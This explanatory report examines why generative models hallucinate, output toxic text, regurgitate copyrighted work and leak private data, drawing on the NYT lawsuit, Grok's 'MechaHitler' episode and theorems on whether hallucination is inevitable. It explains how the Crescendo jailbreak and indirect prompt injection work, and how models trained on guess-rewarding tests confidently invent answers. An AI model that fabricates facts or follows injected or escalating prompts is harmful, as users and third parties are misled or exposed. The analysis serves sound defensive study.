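# Intrinsic failures of generative models and what interface design can do about them

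## How generative models work and four ways they fail

A generative model learns a probability distribution over text, images or other data and produces new samples from it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use generative models of language, and image generators such as Midjourney use models of pictures. These systems sometimes state falsehoods in fluent prose, produce hateful or degrading content, reproduce works that other people own, or disclose personal information. Researchers disagree about how far these failures follow from the way developers build and train the models. Designers have tried to limit the damage at the interface, the last point before a person reads the output. Both the disagreement and the design work depend on what happens between a user's prompt and the reply.

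### From probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the prompt "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example, with a vocabulary of only four tokens, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the calculation again on the longer text. This is sampling. If the first draw yields "all", the next distribution puts 0.77 on "the". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

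P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

so this model would continue with "all the" about 34 percent of the time (0.44 × 0.77).

Always taking the most probable token would be simpler, but the result tends to be generic and repetitive, according to the textbook's companion slides, *Introduction to Large Language Models*. Developers instead tune the randomness with a setting called temperature. The model first computes a raw score u for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

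pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the four probabilities are the ones above. At τ = 0.5 "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" drops to 0.02; at τ = 0.1 "all" takes 0.95; at τ = 10 all four lie between 0.23 and 0.27. Low temperatures generally give more accurate and duller text. They do not guarantee truth, though. If the most probable continuation happens to be false, a model at very low temperature will produce the same falsehood nearly every time.

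Random choice also means that the same prompt can give a different text on each run (Wolfram, *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, 2023). This makes testing harder. *The Price of Intelligence* (Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that recalls a fact correctly on 99 percent of draws and gets it wrong on the remaining 1 percent. A tester who asks once will probably miss the error, but a product with millions of users will produce it daily.

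Many image generators use diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by the text prompt, until a picture remains. Like language models, they learn a distribution from training examples and draw new samples from it, but they refine the whole picture at each step instead of adding one token at a time.

### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, and the model predicts the next token at each position. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The algorithm minimises the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If the training text continues "So long and thanks for" with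 "all", the loss in the example above is about 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53, and the correction is larger.

This quantity doesn't measure truth, ownership or decency. A popular misconception in the training text changes the weights in the same way as a correct statement does. Jurafsky and Martin write that the basic training procedure has no way to ensure that the generated text is correct.

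Pretraining produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A base model is good at continuing documents but unreliable as an assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

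Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with suitable responses (instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. When the reward is based on human preferences, a training item may consist of one request and two candidate replies. In an item on the companion slides, a user asks how to embezzle money. One reply declines and the other suggests fake expense reports, and training shifts probability toward the refusal. For mathematics and code, where software can check the answer, developers can reward correctness. Post-training can therefore make false or abusive output less likely, and developers often intend it to. But the model still samples its answers, and much of what it learned in pretraining remains in the weights.

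### Four failures

A model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Sampling would be expected to produce varied answers like these when no single date has a high probability.

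Researchers define hallucination differently. Russinovich and colleagues include omissions, such as a summary of a meningitis treatment that leaves out one of the two drugs. Others include any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Specialists also use the term "intrinsic hallucination" for an answer that contradicts the prompt, such as a wrong count of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". "Intrinsic" has a different meaning in "intrinsic failure", where it refers to the source of the failure.

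Toxic output is hateful, abusive, harassing or sexually degrading content. A model can produce it even when the user isn't hostile. Jurafsky and Martin describe a 2020 experiment in which Liu and colleagues sent dialogue systems pairs of messages that differed only in a mention of gender or race. Changing "he" to "she" in an ordinary sentence could make the reply more offensive.

Copyright infringement is using a protected work in a way that requires the owner's permission, without that permission or a legal exception. For example, a couple might ask a chatbot for the lyrics of a current pop song to print in their wedding programme. The chatbot can return them in full because models sometimes store passages from their training data. In the United States, the doctrine of fair use may permit transformative uses of protected text, but Jurafsky and Martin consider it unclear whether this still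 holds when a model's output competes with the works it was trained on.

Privacy leakage is the disclosure of personal information to people who should not receive it. For example, when someone types a former classmate's name, a model can respond with her home telephone number, which it learned from a web page during pretraining. Developers filter out sites that are full of personal data, but Jurafsky and Martin judge this filtering insufficient. Information can also leak from sources other than training data, such as the current conversation, a stored memory of earlier ones, or a page that a user has shared more widely than intended.

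A reader can in principle identify hallucination by checking the text against the facts, and toxicity by applying a standard of acceptable speech, although people disagree about such standards and context matters (a history lesson may quote a slur). Copyright infringement and privacy leakage depend on information outside the text, such as the licence, the applicable law and the identity of the recipient. A page of *Moby-Dick* and a page of last year's bestseller may look equally literary, but only the bestseller is still under copyright. A telephone number is harmless in a plumber's advertisement or when the model repeats it to its owner, but it is a serious leak when the model gives it to a stalker. Software that inspects only the output lacks this outside information, so it cannot settle these cases alone.

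### Other ways to divide the ground

Hallucination, toxicity, copyright and privacy are one of several lists of the ways generative models fail. Russinovich and colleagues name three behaviours that they regard as inherent in language models: hallucination, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that manipulates a model into bypassing its safeguards. An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material the model processes for the user, such as an email it has to summarise. The two lists overlap but don't match, because jailbreaks and injections are causes of failure, whereas toxic output and privacy leakage are outcomes. For example, a jailbreak can lead to hate speech, and an injected instruction can lead to a leak.

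The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead sorts risks by origin, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes fabricated information as a malfunction and sexual images made without the subject's consent as malicious use. Jurafsky and Martin add sycophancy (a model's excessive agreement with its user) and emotional dependence on chatbots, both of which the list of four leaves out. The list of four suits a study of interfaces because each item can appear on a user's screen, where a designer might still intervene.

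Most such lists come from experts reasoning about the technology or reviewing one another's work. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) instead used reported incidents. They merged two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and manually selected the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They excluded the OECD's collection because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader.

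Two of the researchers trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, then each coded the rest independently, and they met to resolve every disagreement. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure mode that contributed. They define a failure mode as a way in which the technology, its makers, its users or the surrounding society causes harm or risk. They identified 14 failure modes and grouped them by the stage at which each arises.

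| Stage | Count | Most frequent failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problems with data collection and processing (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

The stage counts add up to 540 because one incident can have several failure modes. The use stage dominates, and much of it consists of deepfakes used for impersonation, scams, and pornographic images of real people. Most incidents harmed people who had not been using the system. Hallucination was the most frequent failure mode among harms to people who did interact with it.

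Of the four failures, only hallucination appears in this table. Li and colleagues classify the other three as harms, in a separate list of 41, with 48 codes for toxic content, 69 for loss of intellectual property or personality rights, and 47 for privacy and security combined. These counts can't be ranked against the 56 hallucinations. The privacy figure also covers more than leakage, including cyberattacks and the secondary use of people's data. The two categories closest to leakage, disclosure and exposure, account for only 13 of the 47.

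The counts also do not measure how often models fail. Fifty-six incidents involved hallucination, but the total number of answers is unknown, so we cannot calculate an error rate. Li and colleagues expect sensational and familiar stories, such as deepfakes, to be over-represented, and they expect people to conceal unsanctioned use at school or work. Harms that build up slowly, such as a decline in critical thinking, rarely produce a single event to report. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, the coders assumed that the advice was wrong.

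A hallucination rate requires a defined set of questions and a count of wrong answers. Russinovich and colleagues cite one medical test in which the rate was 39.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 28.6 percent for its successor, GPT-4, both now old models. According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), hallucinations have become less common. A growing incident database would not contradict that, since more people using a better model may still generate more reports.

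The incidents show that these failures have reached people outside the laboratory, and which other problems occurred alongside them. The preprint by Li and colleagues described most incidents as "caused by" problems of use, but the published version used "associated with", the strongest claim such data can support. Some combinations are still informative. When invented legal citations reached a court, the coders marked both hallucination and improper use, because the system had fabricated the cases and the user had filed them unchecked. One Canadian lawyer said she had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases.

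### Model, system and interface

Someone could have stopped that filing at several points. The developer could have changed the model, for example by training it to decline when it has no reliable answer. Such changes alter the model's output probabilities through the choice of training data or post-training.

Engineers can also address failures in the system around the model. A model is one component of a product, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with web access, content processing and a chat window. Engineers can add retrieval, which searches a database or the web and puts the results in the prompt for the model to draw on. They can add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. They can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's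 text without displaying it. In the lawyer's case, a system could have looked up each citation in a legal database and withheld those it did not find.

The third place is the interface, which is what users see, enter or can do. The same product could have marked the citations as unverified, linked each one to the judgment it named, or required the lawyer to open the source before copying the text. None of these changes the model. Many discussions, including that of Russinovich and colleagues, divide the options only into model and system, and count the interface as part of the system. In practice the interface and the rest of the system do depend on each other, since a link to a judgment helps only if retrieval has found the right one. But an "unverified" label, unlike a filter, works only if the lawyer reads it and then checks the citation.

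## What makes a failure intrinsic rather than a bug

A bug is a departure from a model's intended design, with a specific cause that someone can find and fix. An intrinsic failure follows from what a model is or how developers train it, and no local fix removes it. The distinction matters to a designer who labels citations "unverified" because the model is expected to keep inventing cases. If engineers could fix that fault, the label would be needed only until they did. People use both terms loosely, and several well-known failures don't fit neatly under either.

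### A clear case of a bug

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users could see titles from another person's chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traced the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that linked the company's servers to a cache (a fast temporary store of user data). A server would take a connection to the cache from a shared pool, send a request, collect the reply and return the connection. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the next request on that connection could receive the leftover reply. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type and the user got an error, but occasionally the type matched and the user received someone else's data.

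At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a server change that caused a spike in canceled requests. The same fault may have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four digits of the payment cards of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added checks to confirm that cached data belongs to the user requesting it.

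The language model did not cause the leak. The same titles would have leaked with a different model behind the same cache. Yet the fault was random, since each connection had a small probability of returning the wrong data, so unpredictable behaviour is not enough to make a failure intrinsic.

### Four meanings of "intrinsic"

Researchers who call a failure intrinsic may be making any of four claims, and different evidence would refute each.

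The most sweeping claim is that every possible computable system has the failure, whatever its design or training data. A single counterexample would refute it. For hallucination, Kalai and colleagues propose a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to any question it can't answer with these tools. Whether this refutes the claim depends on the definition of failure. The program never states a falsehood, but under a definition that counts unanswered questions as failures, it fails nearly always. The formal impossibility theorems depend on definitions of this kind.

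A narrower claim is that the failure follows from fitting a model to its training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue this for hallucination in base models. Even if every training document were true, they argue, a base model that matched the statistics of the text would still generate some falsehoods, because some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern it could learn. A base model that fitted its training text well but did not have the failure would refute the claim. Finding an assistant without the failure would not be enough, because post-training can move a model away from the distribution it learned.

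They also consider a model that copies out randomly chosen training documents. If the documents were true, it would make no factual errors, but it would be a poor fit because it could only repeat other people's text and never produce a new sentence.

The failure may instead come from the way developers reward and grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why hallucination persists after post-training. Their explanation would be wrong if confident falsehoods remained as common after developers stopped penalising abstention in training and in the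 main tests. It is the most hopeful of the four claims because people choose the grading and can change it.

Finally, "intrinsic" sometimes means only that current models have the failure and nobody knows how to fix it. This claim stops being true once someone finds a fix, which can happen as soon as the next release.

A failure can follow from a model's design and still disappear when developers improve the design, as happened with letter counting. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The errors came from how the model receives the word, which is as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter, and not from a programming mistake. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before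 it answers), spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. The failure was therefore not a consequence of what a language model is, though in early 2025 someone could reasonably have thought so. Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 was a poor model for the task. Spelling, unlike a stranger's birthday, has a pattern that a better model can use.

### The argument that there is no simple fix

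Russinovich and colleagues start from three premises about language models:

1. Training produces a probability distribution that represents the training data imperfectly and in aggregate. A model with billions of weights cannot perfectly memorise trillions of tokens.
2. Applications usually draw each token at random from that distribution.
3. People can phrase the same thing in very many ways, and models learn to continue text as a person would, so they also reproduce human vulnerability to error and misinterpretation.

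From these they conclude that hallucination, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks are fundamental to how the models operate and have no simple fix.

Each failure follows from the premises in a somewhat different way. Hallucination arises from an imperfect store of facts combined with word-by-word generation. If a model begins its answer to "Is the sky blue?" with "No", it may go on to invent a justification, because each new word depends on the ones already written. Injection works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Post-training can teach the model which instructions to follow, but only as far as that training generalises beyond its examples. Jailbreaks work because the unsavoury material from pretraining remains available, and a user's text can move the conversation into situations that post-training did not cover.

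One of their examples is Crescendo, a jailbreak that starts with innocent requests and escalates gradually. The same approach works on people. Since the model's basic training teaches it to continue text as a human would, they describe the jailbreak's success as "not a bug but a correct system behavior". The developer wanted a refusal. Whether the model departed from its design depends on whether "design" means the developer's wishes or the objective that training optimised.

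The argument doesn't fully account for hallucination. A probabilistic model can be right almost always, since it can give a well-attested fact a probability of 0.999999. The premises rule out a guarantee of perfection, but they don't establish any particular error rate. A model that lacks a fact could also abstain instead of making one up. Incomplete knowledge therefore doesn't explain confident falsehoods without a further reason why models answer anyway. The analysis of grading by Kalai and colleagues provides a reason, which developers could remove.

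Russinovich and colleagues hold that the three problems are inherent "certainly in the present generation of models" and likely in language models as such, especially hallucination and jailbreaks. This conclusion combines the claim about fitting with the claim that no repair is known, and does not extend to every computable system. They are more cautious about injection, which makes sense because they attribute it to the lack of a rigorous separation between instructions and data in current architectures, and a future architecture might provide one.

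Their list also reflects their purpose. All four work at Microsoft, two of them in security, and they write for people who have to build products around an unreliable component. Such readers need to know how the component can fail or be attacked, so the list includes toxic output and privacy leakage only as consequences. An injection can cause a leak even without an attacker. For example, a customer-service model given a customer's email and an internal price list might include the whole list in its reply.

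The premise that a model cannot memorise everything helps to explain why it misremembers facts, but not why it sometimes reproduces a passage exactly. The argument therefore does not extend to copyright, which needs separate evidence about memorisation. Even with that evidence, only the storing and repeating of text might be intrinsic to a model, not any legal or social wrong that follows.

### Whether sampling causes errors

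Random sampling is the easiest of the three premises to test because developers can switch it off. Suppose a model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. Sampling at temperature 1 causes errors 40 percent of the time, and always choosing the most probable token would avoid them. If the probabilities are reversed, always choosing the most probable token gives the wrong answer every time, while sampling gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time.

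DeepSeek-V3's letter counts resemble the swapped case, except that sampling did not help. Over ten trials, the answer varied between 2 and 3 but was never the correct one, 1. Without sampling, the model would presumably have given the same wrong answer each time.

The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so unrestricted sampling can produce even an absurd continuation. To reduce this risk, applications commonly sample only from the most probable tokens (methods known as top-k and top-p), which removes some unlikely errors but leaves the likely ones.

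Russinovich and colleagues concede that randomness does not fully explain hallucination. Even without it, they write, a model might recall a fact for 99 percent of the plausible ways of asking and fail for the rest. A user who chose one of the failing wordings would then get the same wrong answer every time they repeated it. Sampling can therefore cause individual errors, but it cannot explain why hallucination is intrinsic.

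### High scores and lower consistency

Variation between runs and between wordings matters to users, but most benchmarks measure neither. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on both, using 544 prompts that are easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

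The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When one success in repeated attempts was enough, they passed every family of four variants. When they had to answer all four variants correctly across repeated attempts, they averaged 85.8 percent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. Among the 12 models Kelly and colleagues chose as representative, the lowest score on this stricter measure was 18.6 percent.

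The strict score is bound to be lower because it requires more correct answers. Four variants with at least two attempts each make at least eight answers. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right only about 78 percent of the time (0.97⁸). The leading models did better than that, which suggests that their errors cluster on particular questions. They are dependable on most simple questions, but a user cannot easily identify the few on which they are not.

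Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31 percent and miscounted objects 23 percent. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, current models were also consistently weak at visual tasks that people find easy. Longer reasoning, which had largely solved letter counting, helped much less with images than with text. One plausible explanation is that a model can spell out a word it has received as tokens, but if it has misperceived a picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong description. If so, these errors have no known repair. The results don't show that the errors are permanent, and the wide spread between models is evidence against permanence.

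The exam also doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that a failure look absurd. Their percentages therefore apply to questions chosen to expose weak spots.

### Two failures that companies called bugs

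In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, with examples of ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles almost word for word. *OpenAI and journalism* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's reply, called such regurgitation "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero", but also described memorisation as a "failure of the learning process" that is more common when the same content appears repeatedly in the training data. The company also accused the newspaper of manipulating the model, often by pasting in long excerpts.

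Regurgitation differs from the caching fault. OpenAI named repetition as a contributing cause, but it named no faulty component that engineers could replace. If the same article appears on hundreds of websites, memorising it is an effective way to reduce the training loss. Memorisation may defeat the developers' aim of teaching the model general concepts, but the training algorithm has worked as they wrote it. The claim about fitting therefore describes regurgitation better than the word "bug" does, at least for text that appears many times.

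Developers can still remove duplicates before training or block copied passages afterwards. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) tried the newspaper's technique in January 2024, could not reproduce the results and inferred that OpenAI had closed the loophole "at least somewhat". This is weak evidence that the model itself changed, because an output filter would have had the same effect while leaving the articles in the weights. In another case, OpenAI simply withdrew a ChatGPT feature in July 2023, as soon as it learned that the feature could reproduce real-time content in unintended ways.

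Eliminating regurgitation would not have settled the dispute either. Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the newspaper, responded that OpenAI had conceded using the *Times*'s work to build ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024). He objected to the use of the articles in training, and that objection would stand even if the model never repeated a sentence.

The second case is one of toxic output. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and explained the cause in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An update on the night of 7 July had mistakenly restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions and identified the lines responsible, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending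 the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok produced more of it. xAI removed the old code and promised to publish the new system prompt.

So far this looks like a bug with a known cause, start and end. xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). The experiments it described could not establish that, because they varied only the instructions. They could show that certain lines triggered the behaviour, but to show that the model contributed nothing, xAI would also have had to vary the model. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. That content came from users' posts and from what the model had learned, and Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references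 came without any prompting.

Musk gave a different account on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). A foundation model is the large general model beneath a product such as Grok. If he was right, the failure came partly from fitting a model to its training data.

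Whether the failure departed from Grok's intended design is also less clear than xAI's account implies. Someone at xAI had written the old instructions on purpose. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that an update on the Sunday before the episode had told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. That change was also deliberate, though xAI did not name it as a cause.

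The name came back a week later for a different reason. Grok 4, the next version, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompts again, as Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July. The most reasonable reading is that a bug triggered the first episode and the model's own tendencies determined what it wrote. Removing the old instructions fixed the bug, but the model could still produce such text in response to other input.

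### Frequency and responsibility

OpenAI's phrase "rare bug" combines two properties that are largely unrelated, since an intrinsic failure can be rare and a bug can happen constantly until it is fixed. Russinovich and colleagues put hallucination rates as low as 2 percent for some models on short summaries and as high as 50 percent on complex tasks and in fields such as law and healthcare. These figures are from 2024, but they show how much the rate can vary with the model and the task. Knowing that hallucination is intrinsic therefore does little to help a hospital decide whether a particular product is accurate enough to use, so the hospital has to measure the rate on its own questions.

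Calling a failure intrinsic does not excuse a company that releases a product without safeguards. Engineers have more reason to prepare for a known intrinsic failure than for a bug, which can surprise even careful engineers. Russinovich and colleagues call the problem "surmountable" and treat it as a matter of system design. They point out that organisations already rely on fallible people and manage the risk by training them, vetting them and having them check one another's work. They recommend similar layers of defence around models, assuming that each layer will sometimes fail.

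Their own article includes a small example. To support a sentence about controlling access to sensitive data, they left in a reference that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had invented, and they labelled it as invented. The cited paper does not exist, and the link beside it leads to a paper on astrophysics.

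## Whether hallucination can be avoided

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every computable language model gives wrong answers in some possible world, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. Critics accept the proof but doubt that it matters in practice. Other researchers have used statistics to derive a minimum error rate for base models, and some of them think that assistants can still avoid hallucination by declining to answer. However, a model that declines whenever it might be wrong is not very useful.

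### A world in which every model fails

Nobody has a formal definition of truth for ordinary language, so Xu and colleagues work in a simplified world where a function f gives exactly one correct output f(s) for every input string s. A model is any program that turns an input string into an output string and always finishes. Developers may train it on any finite number of correct input-output pairs, for any finite time. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, there is at least one input s for which its output differs from f(s).

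The proof constructs a function f that defeats a whole list of models at once. It uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. Write the models in a list h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training. Then write all possible inputs in a list s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Here are three models on three inputs, with single letters as outputs:

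| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | A | B | A |
| h₁ | C | C | A |
| h₂ | B | A | B |
| True answer f | B | D | C |

h₀ outputs A on s₀, so the true answer for s₀ is defined as the next letter, B. The true answer for s₁ is likewise the letter after h₁'s output on s₁, and so on down the diagonal. Each model hᵢ is therefore wrong on sᵢ, though it may be right elsewhere, as h₂ is on s₀. If the outputs are strings instead of letters, there is always a next one, so the construction also works for an infinite list of models.

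A small change to the argument makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs. The true answer for each input sᵢ must now differ from the outputs of all models from h₀ to hᵢ. Then h₅, for example, is wrong on s₅ and every later input.

The construction needs a list of models that a program can generate. All current language models run in polynomial time (their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length), and Xu and colleagues point out that such a list can contain every polynomial-time model. A single computable model also forms a list, with one entry, so every computable model gets some truth function wrong infinitely often.

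The proof first fixes a list of models, then chooses the truth, f, so that every model on the list gets something wrong. This f is computable, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly. The theorem therefore rules out a single training procedure that succeeds for every possible f, but it doesn't imply that a real model must be wrong about any particular fact, such as the capital of France. Since f allows only one correct output per input, "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination too.

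*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that, because a model cannot eliminate hallucination by internal means such as step-by-step reasoning, external aids such as retrieval and human oversight are indispensable. Retrieval may well be a good idea, but the theorem is a poor reason for it. A model combined with a search program and a fixed database is still a computable function from inputs to outputs, so the diagonal construction applies to it too.

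### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a stronger version, in which a single assignment of correct answers makes every computable model err infinitely often. No program can compute that assignment, since such a program would itself be a model that never erred. They object that the theorem concerns the number of errors, not how often users encounter them.

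Suppose users send prompt 1 half of the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, prompt 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every prompt from 21 onwards is wrong on infinitely many prompts, but users will see an error only about once in a million requests (0.5²⁰).

Suzuki and colleagues then prove that training can push the probability of a hallucination below any level a developer chooses, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. The proof requires that the training prompts follow the same distribution as users' prompts, that every training answer is acceptable, and that there are enough examples. It uses a deliberately simple algorithm, Rote Memorizer, which stores each training prompt with its answer, repeats that answer when the prompt comes up again, and returns an empty string for anything else. Very long prompts are rare under any distribution, so with enough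 data the algorithm will have stored nearly every prompt that users send.

The amount of data that is "enough" grows exponentially with the length of the prompts. With 26 letters and a space there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of exactly 20 characters, and many ordinary questions are longer than that. Suzuki and colleagues also show that every algorithm has this exponential requirement unless it exploits some structure in language. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause lies in the data or the training algorithm, not in the diagonal argument. They don't conclude that real models need this much data.

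Suzuki and colleagues accept the worst case and assume nothing about language, so their argument succeeds as a reply to Xu and colleagues. It is less reassuring for developers, whose training data contain errors and cover only a small part of what people ask. Suzuki and colleagues compare hallucination to data compression, where engineers since Claude Shannon have accepted codes that fail on a huge number of sequences because those sequences almost never occur. But what counts as negligible depends on the use, and a hospital might not accept a similar argument about drug doses.

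### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the missing mass to describe how much a finite training set leaves out. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact from the same source is absent from the training data.

In 1953 I. J. Good published a simple estimate of the missing mass, which goes back to Alan Turing. It is the share of mentions that concern facts mentioned exactly once. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three other people once each. The estimate is then 3 in 10, so about 30 percent of further mentions should concern somebody new. Facts that appear once indicate how quickly new facts are still turning up, whereas a new name would be a surprise if everybody in the corpus had appeared many times. For n mentions, the estimate is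 usually within about 1/√n of the true value, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Kalai and Vempala connect the missing mass to calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. They apply the same idea to whole statements rather than tokens, because people can express one fact in many ways and a single token's probability reveals little about any of them. A calibrated model must give each group of statements it treats as equally likely the same total probability that the group has in the source. If unseen facts make up 20 percent of the source, the model has to place about 20 percent of its probability on statements outside its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to false statements.

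This applies only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, such as the sum of two numbers, which it can work out from a general rule. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful, like a forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day.

### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues later derived the same result from a more general one, which also covers prompts and the reply "I don't know". They compare generating text with judging whether a given text is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contain no errors. Now set an exam in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are random errors. A base model can take this exam without further training. If the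 model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". Write err for the share of errors in the model's own output and err_iiv for its failure rate on the exam ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

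To derive the formula, let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Twice the failure rate on the exam is the share of training text that falls outside A plus the share of all possible errors that fall inside A. Each error inside A has a probability above 1/|E|, so together these errors add at least their share of all possible errors to the model's own error rate, err. The share of training text outside A differs by δ from the share of the model's output outside A. That output consists of errors, which also count toward err, and valid texts, which each have a probability of at most 1/|E| and so contribute at most |V|/|E| in total. Adding these terms gives the formula.

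Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts in A, training could easily lower the loss by multiplying their probabilities by a constant. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Some facts have no pattern that would help with the exam. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each invented a different title, and none gave the right year. For facts like these they assume that chance picks one correct answer to each question from a set of possible answers, and they count "I don't know" as valid. With a probability of at least 99 percent, any base model then satisfies

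err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the probability that the model gives a false answer when questions come up as often as they do in training. N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question, and min|E| is the smallest such number across all questions. δ is the miscalibration at the threshold 1/min|E|.

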